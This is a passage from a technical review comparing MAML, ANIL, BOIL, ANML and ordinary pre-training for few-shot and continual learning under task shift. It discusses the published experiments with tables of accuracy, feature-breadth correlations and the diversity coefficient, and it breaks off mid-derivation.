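Ordinary pre-training, the simplest approach, trains a network on all the labelled classes at once, with no practice tasks. Each later task then gets a new output layer, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Some researchers expect this to work as well as MAML or ANIL, or better, because a network that has learned to tell many classes apart already has features that suit new ones. It also takes less computation, since training needs no inner loop. Most of the evidence comes from tests on a single new task, and ordinary pre-training has done less well on streams of tasks.

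### Early comparisons on single tasks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, found that earlier work had underestimated ordinary pre-training because it left out data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images), so the network overfitted. With augmentation, the accuracy of ordinary pre-training on miniImageNet with five examples per class rose from 54.5% to 62.5%, about the same as MAML's 62.7%.

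They then compared small and deep networks, and tested networks on a dataset not used in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 5-way 5-shot tasks. ResNet-18 is a standard 18-layer image network.

| Pre-training data | New tasks | Network | Ordinary pre-training | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | other CUB species | 4 layers | 64.2 | 75.8 |
| CUB (birds) | other CUB species | ResNet-18 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
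| miniImageNet | other miniImageNet classes | 4 layers | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| miniImageNet | other miniImageNet classes | ResNet-18 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| miniImageNet | CUB species | ResNet-18 | 65.6 | 51.3 |

The best-known result in favour of ordinary pre-training under task shift is its 14-point lead over MAML when a deep network, ResNet-18, moved from miniImageNet to birds. With a small network on birds, MAML led by almost 12 points. But with ResNet-18, ordinary pre-training already led by almost nine points on new miniImageNet classes, so its lead grew by only about six points when the dataset changed.

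MAML also made only a few updates per task, while the ordinary pre-training baseline made 100 updates to its new output layer. When Chen and colleagues gave MAML 100 updates as well, its accuracy on birds improved markedly, so part of its deficit came from stopping too early.

Ordinary pre-training doesn't always do better when the dataset changes. In another experiment, networks trained on Omniglot's non-Latin characters were tested on handwritten digits and Latin letters from EMNIST. MAML scored 72.0% and ordinary pre-training 63.9% with one example per class, and 88.2% and 86.0% with five. The networks had only four layers and were trained without augmentation, which Chen and colleagues give as the reason for ordinary pre-training's weaker result.

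In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) merged all the pre-training tasks into one large classification problem, trained a network on it, froze the body and fitted a linear classifier to each new support set. A four-layer network trained this way reached 71.6% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, compared with MAML's published 63.1%, although MAML's network was half as wide.

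The paper's widest test of task shift used Meta-Dataset, which contains ten image collections, including fungi, traffic signs and sketches. A network trained only on ImageNet averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the best earlier results, even though those results used the best of seven methods and three networks for each collection. The network scored higher on nine of the ten collections and lower on aircraft (63.1% compared with 68.7%).

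Tasks can be merged in this way only if their labels don't conflict. Tian and colleagues point out that in the usual benchmarks each image belongs to the same class in every task, so many small problems can become one large one. Merging seems to matter, because accuracy with one example per class fell from 62.0% to 58.5% when they gave each class its own classifier on top of a shared body. If the factory's tasks included sorting the same shirts by fabric and by owner, each shirt would have two labels, and simple merging would no longer work. The sine-wave tasks in the original MAML experiment conflict in the same way.

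Ordinary pre-training may not need labels. Tian and colleagues trained a larger network on miniImageNet with a self-supervised method, which learns from the images alone. The network scored 73.9% on 5-way 5-shot tasks, compared with 73.8% for its counterpart trained with labels. However, they don't extend their conclusion to all of meta-learning, and suggest that MAML may still be preferable in areas such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards.

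More recent evidence from outside image recognition favours meta-learning. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) reports that meta-learning almost always beat ordinary deep learning on the test with the strongest shift, and that its advantage was clearest when data were scarce. It also found that more training data could leave models "dug-in", so that they needed more examples to learn a strongly shifted task. In those cases, training from scratch was a serious alternative to either kind of pre-training, much as Online Adam was for font recognition in OSAKA. The study again used separate tasks rather than a continuous stream.

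### Three objectives

Raghu and colleagues had found that MAML barely changes the body when it learns a task, so in practice it behaves much like a frozen network with a new output layer. It is therefore odd that the two should differ so much under task shift. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, looked for the reason in what each method optimises. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θₜ for the weights after t updates on a task, the methods minimise the following losses, averaged over the pre-training data:

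- Ordinary pre-training: L(θ₀)
- Reptile: L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) + … + L(θ_{T−1})
- MAML: L(θ_T)

Ordinary pre-training optimizes weights to perform well immediately, whereas MAML's objective doesn't include initial performance. Reptile falls between the two because it includes the loss before every update.

Huisman and colleagues illustrated the difference with a single weight x and two tasks, whose losses are 1.3(x − 5)² and (x − 100)². Ordinary pre-training settles at about 46, where the average loss is lowest. MAML's best starting point is a larger x when it is allowed 25 updates, because the first task has the steeper loss and its larger updates make up for starting further away. With a step size of 0.01, for example, the best starting point would be about 48 for five updates and 54 for 25.

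A second version replaces the loss of the second task with 2750 − 5x wherever x is 50 or less, which creates a long, gentle slope on the left. Ordinary pre-training now ends at about 7, near the minimum of the first task, because the slope of the second task is too gentle to move it far from there. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update on the second task would then move x by only 0.05, so reaching the steeper part would take about 860 updates. MAML with 25 updates settles at about 85, from which it can learn both tasks. With only five updates, it does no better than ordinary pre-training if its own training begins on the gentle slope.

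The toy problem favours MAML, and both of its tasks are used in pre-training. It can therefore explain why MAML does well on familiar tasks, but not why MAML fails on unfamiliar ones. Huisman and colleagues propose that MAML can specialise because it isn't trained to perform well before adapting to a task. Its features only have to support fast learning on tasks like those in pre-training, whereas ordinary pre-training has to separate all the classes at once and so learns a broader set of features.

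Two experiments with images support the first part of this explanation. MAML normally begins each task with a meta-learned output layer, while ordinary pre-training begins with a random one. When Huisman and colleagues gave MAML a random output layer, its accuracy fell, and additional updates did not fully restore it. MAML's accuracy therefore partly depends on the output layer's starting values, which meta-training has fitted to the kind of task used in pre-training.

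They also varied the number of support examples in pre-training while always testing with one example per class. MAML did worse the more support examples it was pre-trained with. A model with a single example can easily overfit, and MAML apparently learns to avoid this only if pre-training also uses one example per class. If the robot were pre-trained with 20 images of each object, it could learn less well from the one image that its owner provides.

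### Do broader features explain the difference?

Huisman and colleagues tested the second part of the explanation by measuring how broad the features were. They froze the body after pre-training and added an output layer with one unit for every class in the test set. They trained this layer on 60% of the test images in the ordinary way and measured its accuracy on the other 40%. High accuracy means the features can separate all the new classes when there is plenty of data.

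Ordinary pre-training had the highest score in all four settings, two of which involved a change of dataset. MAML's score fell as the network got deeper. But with the four-layer network, MAML was the most accurate method on actual 5-way 1-shot tasks in all four settings, so broader features evidently did not guarantee better learning from one example per class.

The correlations between the breadth of the features and 1-shot accuracy show how loose the connection is. The column for all methods includes Reptile:

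| Pre-training data | Test data | All methods | Ordinary pre-training | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 0.34 | 0.82 | −0.77 |
| miniImageNet | CUB | 0.39 | 0.71 | −0.85 |
| CUB | CUB | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| CUB | miniImageNet | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

A few of these figures support the proposed explanation. For either test dataset, the correlation across methods is higher when pre-training used the other dataset, as one would expect if broad features matter more under task shift. When ordinary pre-training is considered alone, broader features were usually associated with better few-shot learning.

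The effect is small, though, since a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in accuracy. In the move from miniImageNet to birds, where MAML's failure is best documented, the correlation for MAML is strongly negative, so the MAML networks with narrower features tended to learn the new bird tasks better. This counts against the idea that narrow features caused the failure.

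The correlations for single methods are also fragile, because each rests on only 15 results, from five runs of three networks. Anything else that changes with network depth could produce a strong correlation in either direction, and Huisman and colleagues urge "utmost care" in reading them. They conclude that over-specialisation may explain why MAML fails on out-of-distribution tasks, but they found no general correlation across the three methods.

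The experiments establish that ordinary pre-training learns broader features than MAML and that MAML is sensitive to its training conditions. It remains open whether MAML fails because its features are narrower. Huisman and colleagues suggest penalising MAML for narrow features. This would test the explanation more directly, because it would change the features while keeping the network and the data the same. Alternatively, the pre-training tasks in such comparisons may have varied too little for meta-learning to show an advantage.

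### Resetting the output weights

A network learning from a stream can overwrite its output layer even if its features are excellent, and none of these experiments covers that problem. In *Reset It and Forget It*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) examined why ANML forgets so little. Several of them had helped develop ANML, and they suspected that its success came less from meta-learning than from a minor step in its training procedure, resetting the output weights before each practice sequence.

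Resetting the output weights changes what the body of the network learns. Normally the output layer and the body adapt to each other over thousands of updates. After a reset, the gradient that reaches the body depends on random output weights, so it changes the features to suit an output layer that has not yet learned the class. The network is in the same situation each time it meets a new class after deployment. OML's training also included resets, but Javed and White had treated them as inessential.

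Frati and colleagues separated the ingredients by building several forms of pre-training, each with and without resets:

- Ordinary pre-training on shuffled batches. Here the resets apply to the entire output layer, once per pass through the data.
- Alternating training. The network learns a series of images of one class, one at a time, then takes an ordinary gradient step on a batch that mixes many classes. It carries on from the resulting weights.
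- Alternating training with a meta-gradient, which replaces the batch step with an outer-loop update like MAML's.

The last of these is ANML without its neuromodulatory network. All models then froze their bodies and learned new classes one after another, with a fresh output layer. The Omniglot stream had 600 new characters, as in the original ANML study, and the miniImageNet stream had 20 new classes with 30 images each. The table gives final accuracy in per cent:

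| Pre-training | Omniglot, no resets | Omniglot, resets | miniImageNet, no resets | miniImageNet, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.0 | 56.4 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Alternating | 42.6 | 57.0 | 22.0 | 30.2 |
| Alternating, with meta-gradient | 42.2 | 67.6 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| ANML | 41.5 | 67.0 | – | – |

Without resets, the four methods scored about the same on Omniglot, so neither sequential training nor the meta-gradient made a measurable difference there. Resets raised the accuracy of ordinary pre-training by 14 points, putting it 15 points above ANML without resets. The neuromodulatory network was unnecessary, since removing it left accuracy at 67.6%.

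These results also change the interpretation of an earlier comparison by Beaulieu and colleagues, in which ordinary pre-training scored under 3% on a stream of the same length. That network had a different design and kept updating its last two layers during the stream, while the networks here updated only the last one. The score of 42.0% without any resets suggests that the original baseline was weak because of how it learned the stream, not simply because it lacked meta-learning.

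In *NeuMoSync*, Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) keep ANML's idea of a controller that modulates the network but drop the meta-learning, which they think takes a lot of computation and depends on access to a full distribution of tasks. Their controller learns together with the rest of the network by standard gradient descent during the stream. They report strong plasticity, with the largest gains on tasks with random labels. This is evidence that modulation can be useful without meta-learning, but it doesn't show which kind of pre-training is better.

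### What the meta-gradient still adds

Defenders of meta-learning can reply that Frati and colleagues' own figures show a clear benefit. With resets, the meta-gradient raised accuracy on Omniglot from 57.0% to 67.6%. It had no effect without resets, so the benefit depends on using both. Ordinary pre-training with resets still falls 11 points short of the full method. Resets explain most, but not all, of ANML's advantage over ordinary pre-training.

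On miniImageNet, the meta-gradient appears to do harm. Alternating training with resets and no meta-gradient gave the best result, 30.2%, seven points above the version with a meta-gradient. But that version may have performed below its potential, since its accuracy on the pre-training classes was only 17.1% and varied widely between runs, compared with 36.3% for alternating training. When Frati and colleagues let the entire network learn during the stream, alternating training led by only 1.4 points (22.6% to 21.2%). The meta-gradient still helped on Omniglot under those conditions, with 40.3% accuracy compared with 35.2% without it.

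The miniImageNet figures also count against ordinary pre-training. With 20 classes, random guessing would score 5%, and ordinary pre-training reached only 7.3% even with resets. Alternating training scored about four times as high. It takes little compute because it uses only ordinary gradient steps, but it still gives the model practice at learning in sequence. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for dropping the compute-heavy part of meta-learning than for dropping that practice.

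Ordinary pre-training failed on this stream even though its features were usable. When the whole network was trained on the same new images in shuffled batches, with five passes through the data, ordinary pre-training without resets scored 34.4% on miniImageNet and the version with a meta-gradient scored 34.6%. This test differs from the stream in more than the order of the images, but the near-tie suggests that learning in sequence was the main difficulty.

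Testing a network on its pre-training classes would not reveal this weakness. On miniImageNet, the network with ordinary pre-training and resets had the highest accuracy on those classes, 47.5%, but one of the two lowest on the continual-learning stream. An engineer who chose a network by its pre-training accuracy would have picked one that could hardly learn from the stream.

Network size may also matter. Frati and colleagues tested VGG-16, a much larger network, only on shuffled learning. On a dataset of natural images with 20 similar pictures per class, resets raised the accuracy of ordinary pre-training from 22.7% to 33.1%. Alternating training with resets reached 31.0%, so practice in sequence added nothing in this test. It is unknown whether such practice would have helped VGG-16 on a stream.

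Frati and colleagues tested long streams, but in every experiment the new classes came from the same dataset as the pre-training classes, which is the mildest task shift. Chen, Tian and Huisman tested larger shifts but no streams. A robot moving from a factory to a home would face a long stream and a larger shift together.

### Recent streams from other domains

No published study appears to compare MAML or ANIL with well-matched ordinary pre-training on a stream of tasks from another domain. Recent work has mostly combined the two kinds of pre-training. *MetaCLBench* (2025), a benchmark of meta-continual learning on small devices, found that ordinary pre-training before meta-training raised accuracy by an average of 13.98% on two collections of everyday sounds. Without it, ANML and OML reached only about 5% accuracy. So meta-continual learning may depend on good features that it does not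 reliably learn by itself.

MePo provides the closest comparison on streams of a different kind. An ablation by Sun and colleagues separates its practice on artificial task sequences from its correction to the output layer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points averaged over the stream, when they added the practice alone to two existing continual learning methods, MVP and MISA:

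| Ordinary pre-training of the network | ImageNet-R, MVP | ImageNet-R, MISA | CUB, MVP | CUB, MISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, with labels | +4.8 | +0.8 | +1.9 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet-21K without labels, then ImageNet-1K with labels | +6.2 | +5.8 | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| ImageNet-21K, without labels | +8.8 | +9.3 | +11.0 | +20.8 |

Meta-learning made almost no difference with the strongest ordinary pre-training and the better of the two methods. The changes of 0.8 and −0.6 points are well within the spread between runs. Meta-learning helped a great deal when the network had never trained on labels, but not enough to make up for the weaker ordinary pre-training. On the bird stream with MISA, the network trained without labels reached 39.4% after meta-learning, while the one trained with labels had 65.4% before it.

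Some of the large gains in the bottom row may come from labels rather than meta-learning. The practice sequences consist of labelled images, which were the first labels that network had seen. The ablation has no control that trains the network on the same labelled images in the ordinary way. Sun and colleagues' later method, MePo++, builds the sequences from clusters of unlabelled images, which would make it possible to separate the effect of practice from that of labels.

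The gain also depended on the type of meta-learning. On ImageNet-R, with MISA and the network from the middle row, OML's training added 0.58 points and MePo's added about six. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to MePo's inner loop, which changes every layer.

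## Whether a new task needs new features or only a new output layer

The three views disagree partly about how much of a network has to change to learn an unfamiliar task. If the pre-trained features still separate the new classes, the body can stay frozen, and the network can forget only through its output layer. If they don't, a frozen body limits accuracy no matter how many examples the network trains on, as in the x₂ example. This limit probably affected OSAKA's font task.

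Most experiments on this question use single new tasks, so they don't measure forgetting.

### Which layers MAML's inner loop changes

Raghu and colleagues took networks that MAML had trained on miniImageNet and stopped the inner loop from changing some layers at test time. They froze the first of the body's four layers, then the first two, and so on. The figures are accuracy in per cent on 5-way tasks:

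| Frozen layers | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| First | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| First two | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| First three | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| All four | 46.3 | 61.0 |

Freezing the whole body lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with one example per class and by 2.1 with five. Updating the body therefore helps a little when there is more data.

Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's features before and after the inner loop, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The layers before the output layer scored above 0.9, and the output layer scored below 0.5. This pattern was already present after 10,000 of the 30,000 training steps. They concluded that MAML succeeds mainly by reusing features.

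A further test also removed the output layer. This procedure, called NIL (no inner loop), compares each query image's features with those of the support images and gives more weight to the labels of the most similar ones. It makes no updates for a new task. NIL scored 62.2% on miniImageNet with five examples per class, compared with 61.5% for ANIL, so good features were enough on these tasks even without a trained output layer.

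With the same procedure, MAML's features scored 61.5%, features from ordinary pre-training 54.4%, and features from an untrained network 43.2%. Random guessing scores 20%, so the untrained network's features achieved more than half of MAML's improvement over guessing. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* found a similar figure for ordinary pre-training without data augmentation, so MAML's lead over ordinary pre-training may come from a weak baseline.

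All the test tasks used new classes from the same dataset as the training tasks. Raghu and colleagues mainly studied benchmarks such as Omniglot and miniImageNet, and suggest repeating the work on other datasets. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still explains how MAML works by its reusable features, but that explanation is based on tasks similar to those used in training.

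The freezing test also shows only which layers MAML's inner loop relies on. That loop took five steps of size 0.01 in training, and steps this small probably lead the outer loop to learn features that work almost unchanged. Larger changes to the body might help a method that learned to make them.

### BOIL

Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, built such a method by turning ANIL around. BOIL stands for "body only update in inner loop". The inner loop changes the body and leaves the output layer alone:

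b′ᵢ = b − α ∇b L(b, w; Sᵢ), with w unchanged

A network with a fixed output layer can cope with arbitrary labels, but its body has to change for every task, including familiar ones. The output layer holds one fixed vector for each label, and the network predicts the label whose vector best matches an image's features. If label 1 means mugs in one task and kettles in the next, the inner loop has to move the features of mugs towards label 1's vector in the first task and the features of kettles towards it in the second.

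Oh and colleagues tested all three methods on miniImageNet, on birds (CUB) and on Cars, a dataset of car models. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 5-way 5-shot tasks with a four-layer network:

| Pre-training data | New tasks | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 61.8 | 63.0 | 66.5 |
| miniImageNet | Cars | 44.6 | 46.6 | 50.6 |
| miniImageNet | CUB | 53.1 | 55.8 | 60.9 |
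| Cars | Cars | 53.2 | 62.0 | 75.2 |
| Cars | miniImageNet | 30.6 | 35.4 | 44.5 |
| Cars | CUB | 32.2 | 38.0 | 45.9 |
| CUB | Cars | 41.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |

BOIL scored highest in every row, and Oh and colleagues argue that changing the features matters most when the domain changes. The figures support this only in part. After pre-training on miniImageNet, BOIL's lead over ANIL grew from about three points on miniImageNet to four on cars and five on birds. But after pre-training on cars, its lead shrank from 13 points on other cars to nine on miniImageNet and eight on birds. Relative gains support the argument better. After pre-training on cars, BOIL's margin over random guessing was more than twice MAML's on miniImageNet, compared with about 1.7 times MAML's on cars.

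ANIL also beat MAML in every row, although only MAML could change its body. Being able to change the body evidently isn't enough, and updating both parts at once may even lower accuracy. When Oh and colleagues let BOIL's output layer learn with a tenth of the body's step size, accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 66.5% to 38.8%. Perhaps the features cannot settle while the output layer's vectors, which they are moving towards, are also changing.

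Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suit BOIL better than MAML or ANIL, but they report that BOIL still performed best when each method had settings that suited it. In the main tests, all three methods took one inner step of size 0.5, fifty times the size Raghu and colleagues used.

One of their own controls weakens the case for new features. They dropped the output layer and assigned each query image to the class whose average support features were most similar. With this procedure, ANIL's unchanged features scored 66.1% on miniImageNet and 49.6% on cars. BOIL with its output layer scored 66.5% and 50.6%, so its lead over ANIL shrank to one point or less. So the features learned on miniImageNet were nearly good enough for cars, but ANIL's output layer did not make full use of them in one step. The control did not cover networks pre-trained on cars, where BOIL's lead was larger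 and missing features may have mattered more.

BOIL itself reuses most of the body. Its inner step noticeably changed only the last of the four layers, leaving the earlier ones, which respond to colours, lines and simple shapes, much the same. Before that step, BOIL's features barely distinguished between cars, with 30.3% accuracy in the test without an output layer. Accuracy rose to 50.4% after the step.

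BOIL still outperformed ANIL and MAML with a larger network, ResNet-12. When trained on miniImageNet and tested on cars, BOIL scored 49.7%, ANIL 45.1% and MAML 43.5%. When trained on cars and tested on miniImageNet, BOIL scored 45.9%, ANIL 35.0% and MAML 34.4%.

BOIL's advantage was less clear in *Model-Agnostic Learning to Meta-Learn* (Devos and Dandi, 2020), whose plan reviewers approved before the main experiments. On photographs from eight broad categories absent from pre-training, with five examples per class, BOIL reached 65.7% accuracy, ANIL 62.8% and MAML 62.1%, each with a margin of error above two points. On 16 unseen Omniglot alphabets, MAML was slightly ahead of both. Devos and Dandi describe BOIL's lead over ANIL as consistent but not significant.

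### Which part of the body has to change

ANIL and BOIL each fix in advance which part of the network may learn, but the best choice depends on how the task changes. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) pre-trained networks in the ordinary way and then updated one block of layers at a time on a small set of new examples. When the images became blurred or noisy, updating the first block worked best. When the broad classes stayed the same but contained new subgroups, such as other kinds of vegetable, updating a middle block worked best. When every label y became 9 − y, updating the output layer worked best.

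Two of their tests used shifts that arise in practice. Camelyon17 contains medical images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images of buildings in different regions and years. The figures are accuracy in per cent on the new data:

| Layers updated | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| First layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
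| Output layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Medical images from different hospitals differ in lighting, which the first layer can correct, while satellite images from different regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers represent. In both tests, training the best choice of layers added 9.4 points to accuracy. Training only the output layer added 3.9 points on the medical images and 1.4 on the satellite images (FMoW), although some of the FMoW results varied by several points between runs.

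Lee and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a stream, in which a network adapted to unlabeled, distorted ImageNet photographs and either reset before each image or kept its updates. When all layers learned, accuracy was 47.8% with resets and 1.8% without them. When only the first block learned, it was 46.7% with resets and 49.0% without. The test did not return to earlier kinds of image, so it doesn't measure forgetting in the usual sense, but it shows that a body can keep learning without its accuracy collapsing if the right layers stay fixed.

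*Learning where to learn* also lets the outer loop choose which weights to freeze in the inner loop. It freezes a weight when updates from the support set and the query set tend to move that weight in opposite directions. On miniImageNet with five examples per class, this froze about 75% of the weights and gave 67.0% accuracy, slightly above BOIL's 66.5%. With one example per class, it froze 79%. The method also beat MAML and ANIL when the dataset changed. However, it chooses the frozen weights on the pre-training tasks, so a later task could still need to update one of them.

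Some current work adapts part of the network along with the output layer. *Few-Shot Left Atrial Wall Segmentation in 3D LGE MRI via Meta-Learning* (2026) uses MAML to outline part of the heart in medical scans. Its inner loop changes only the output layer and the block just before it, while the rest of the network learns in the outer loop. This restriction is meant to keep learning stable when there are few examples. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) changes the architecture instead, and finds that its HyperResNets adapt faster under MAML than standard ResNets.

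### Six streams with different demands on the features

Razavi Rohani and colleagues ran the most direct recent test on streams of tasks, comparing NeuMoSync with MAML and ANML. They meta-trained MAML on tasks from the same distribution as each stream and reset it to its starting weights before every new task. They kept ANML's early layers frozen throughout and let its output layer keep learning without resets.

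The streams make different demands:

- Tiny ImageNet splits: each task introduces two new classes of photographs. Features that describe shapes and textures can carry over.
- CIFAR-100 splits: each task introduces five new classes, again with shared features.
- Shuffled CIFAR-10: the ten classes stay the same, but they swap labels from task to task. One task may label every cat 3 and the next may label every cat 7. Features that separate the classes remain valid, and only their pairing with the labels changes.
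- Permuted MNIST: each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. The digits keep their labels, but the first layer has to learn again what each pixel means.
- Random labels, on MNIST or CIFAR-10: each task gives 1,200 images arbitrary labels, one image at a time. Two pictures of cats may have different labels, so recognising cats is no help, and the network has to memorise individual images.

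The table gives average accuracy in per cent at the end of each task, on the images the network was learning. It also includes continual backprop, a method without meta-learning that keeps training one network and resets units that have stopped being useful:

| Stream | MAML | ANML | NeuMoSync | Continual backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet splits | 88.0 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-100 splits | 75.3 | 80.1 | 78.7 | 72.4 |
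| Shuffled CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 30.4 | 92.8 | 90.1 |
| Permuted MNIST | 60.4 | 47.2 | 74.4 | 69.2 |
| Random labels, MNIST | 20.2 | 12.3 | 58.7 | 36.4 |
| Random labels, CIFAR-10 | 21.6 | 14.3 | 64.7 | 38.2 |

MAML beat continual backprop on the three streams where tasks share features, and lost on the three where they share few or none. With random labels, it scored only about twice the 10% expected from random guessing, because no features it could learn would help with the next set of labels. Task shift can't explain the low score, since MAML had been trained on the same distribution of tasks.

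The number of updates is a possible alternative explanation. MAML's inner loop took five steps in meta-training, whereas a random-label task took thousands. But MAML did well on the Tiny ImageNet tasks, which also took about 1,500 updates each.

NeuMoSync's scores suggest that tasks with random labels have something in common. Razavi Rohani and colleagues think its controller learns a general way to memorise as it goes through the stream of tasks. That would be knowledge about how to learn, and starting weights alone may not be able to store it.

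ANML's 30.4% on shuffled labels is harder to interpret. A new output layer could in principle handle this stream, but these scores include the images used for learning, and a network can raise them by memorising particular images, which is harder with frozen layers. ANML also had to overwrite old labels on the same ten outputs, while MAML started afresh. Razavi Rohani and colleagues suggest that training ANML not to forget made it slower to learn. On the two split streams, where each new class had its own output, ANML scored higher than any other method in the table.

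Razavi Rohani and colleagues compared these baselines with their own method, NeuMoSync. They report one set of meta-training settings for MAML and ANML, with 1,000 outer-loop steps, while the published version of ANML used 20,000. More training could change the smaller gaps but is unlikely to close the gaps of around 40 points with random labels. Both baselines beat NeuMoSync on the Tiny ImageNet splits, which suggests that the comparison wasn't heavily biased against them.

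### Which shifts an output layer can absorb

| Change in the tasks | What has to change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same classes swap labels | Output layer | The flipped labels tested by Lee and colleagues |
| New classes that the old features separate | Output layer, though changing the end of the body may add a few points | Raghu and colleagues; Oh and colleagues |
| A labelling rule that uses something the body discards | Body | OSAKA's font task |
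| Blurred, darker or scrambled images | First layers | Lee and colleagues; Permuted MNIST |
| New kinds of object or scene | Often the later layers of the body | Oh and colleagues; FMoW |
| Labels without any pattern | Whatever it takes to memorise each example; no starting weights contain useful features | Random-label streams |

These categories depend on what the body has learned, so the same request can fall into different ones. Suppose the family wants its shirts sorted by owner. If the owners wear different sizes and the robot's features encode size, a new output layer is enough. If the only clue is a name tag that the factory trained the robot to ignore, the body has to change. If the shirts are identical and unmarked, neither preparation nor further learning will help.

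With plenty of labelled shirts, an engineer could use Huisman and colleagues' test to check the features. Low accuracy would suggest that features are missing or that the labels follow no visible pattern. The owner labels only three shirts, which is too few for this test, so the robot has to choose which layers to update without the test result.

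## Whether more varied pre-training tasks make up for the difference

Defenders of MAML can argue that it fails under task shift because the pre-training tasks were too alike. In every miniImageNet task, a network must tell five kinds of photographed object apart, so the outer loop optimizes only for that kind of task. If so, engineers should keep MAML but pre-train on more varied tasks. The theorem by Collins and colleagues is consistent with this argument, because its guarantee that MAML and ANIL find the shared features holds only if the pre-training tasks cover all of them.

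### The diversity coefficient

Testing this claim requires a measure of variety. Counting classes is not enough, since a thousand species of bird may differ less than ten unrelated objects. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, proposed the diversity coefficient, which is the average distance between two tasks drawn at random from a benchmark. A program computes it in four steps:

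1. It takes a fixed network, called the probe network, and fits a new output layer to the task.
2. For each weight of the probe, it averages the squared gradient of log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives label y for input x. A large value means that the predictions depend strongly on that weight.
3. It lists these values as a vector, which serves as a fingerprint of the task.
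4. It repeats this for many tasks and averages the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between pairs of fingerprints.

The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the probe has three weights and two tasks have the fingerprints (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1). The distance between them is 1 − 16/17, or about 0.06, because both tasks rely mainly on the first weight. A task with the fingerprint (0, 1, 4) would be about 0.94 from the first task.

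Miranda and colleagues obtained coefficients between 0.06 and 0.12 for miniImageNet and between 0.06 and 0.10 for CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs, using 500 tasks from each. All of these are low, but they depend on the probe. One probe gave 0.062 for miniImageNet and another gave 0.117. Two probes with random weights gave CIFAR-FS the higher coefficient, while two trained on ImageNet gave miniImageNet the higher one. A small difference in the coefficient is therefore weak evidence that one benchmark is more varied than another.

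They then compared MAML with ordinary pre-training on these two benchmarks, using the same network and optimiser for both and training until the results stopped improving. On miniImageNet, MAML reached 62.4% after five inner steps. Ordinary pre-training reached 60.1% with a fully fitted output layer, and the margins of error overlap. The lead that Tian and colleagues had reported for ordinary pre-training disappeared. However, the ordinary pre-trained network scored only 25.1% when it learned each task by MAML's five steps, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

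Both benchmarks have low variety, so the near-tie could not show whether variety matters.

### Twenty-one benchmarks

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, extended the comparison to 21 benchmarks, some of which combine several image collections. They counted a benchmark as varied if its coefficient exceeded 0.146, roughly the average. They measured the difference between the methods with Cohen's d:

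d = (mean accuracy of ordinary pre-training − mean accuracy of MAML) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much accuracy varies from one test task to the next, so a positive d favours ordinary pre-training.

The average effect size (d) was +0.09 on benchmarks with low variety, favouring ordinary pre-training, and −0.105 on varied ones, favouring MAML. Statisticians usually call an effect below 0.2 small. In most of these experiments, one percentage point of accuracy corresponded to a d of about 0.06, so the averages amount to advantages of roughly 1.5 and 1.75 points. The direction fits the claim about variety, but the differences are too small to help an engineer much in choosing between the methods.

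Results on single benchmarks differed far more. The table gives d for some of the benchmarks with low variety, when MAML took five inner steps:

| Benchmark | First-order MAML | Full MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | +1.33 | +1.24 |
| Flowers | +1.22 | +0.38 |
| miniImageNet | +0.41 | +0.21 |
| CIFAR-FS | −0.27 | −0.60 |
| Aircraft | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Birds (CUB) | −0.57 | −1.04 |

Across the low-variety benchmarks, ordinary pre-training won 20 comparisons and MAML won 19. MAML did best on birds and aircraft, where all the classes belong to one narrow category, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Most of these results must depend on something other than variety.

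The evidence from varied benchmarks is also weaker than the average suggests. In the main comparison on these benchmarks, more than half of the results showed no meaningful difference. Miranda and colleagues left these ties out of the average, and including them would have brought it closer to zero. On Meta-Dataset, which Tian and colleagues also used, ordinary pre-training performed slightly better than MAML with five inner steps and as well as MAML with ten, based on one pair of training runs.

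### Variety and distance

These benchmarks draw their test tasks from the same collections as their pre-training tasks, so the diversity coefficient measures how far apart tasks are within a benchmark, not how far they are from tasks elsewhere. Training on birds, aircraft, textures and handwriting gives a network varied tasks, but a later task such as sorting laundry by owner could be equally far from all of them.

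The one-weight example shows why the distinction matters. If the pre-training targets have a mean of 0 and a variance of v, MAML minimises

0.18 × (v + θ²)

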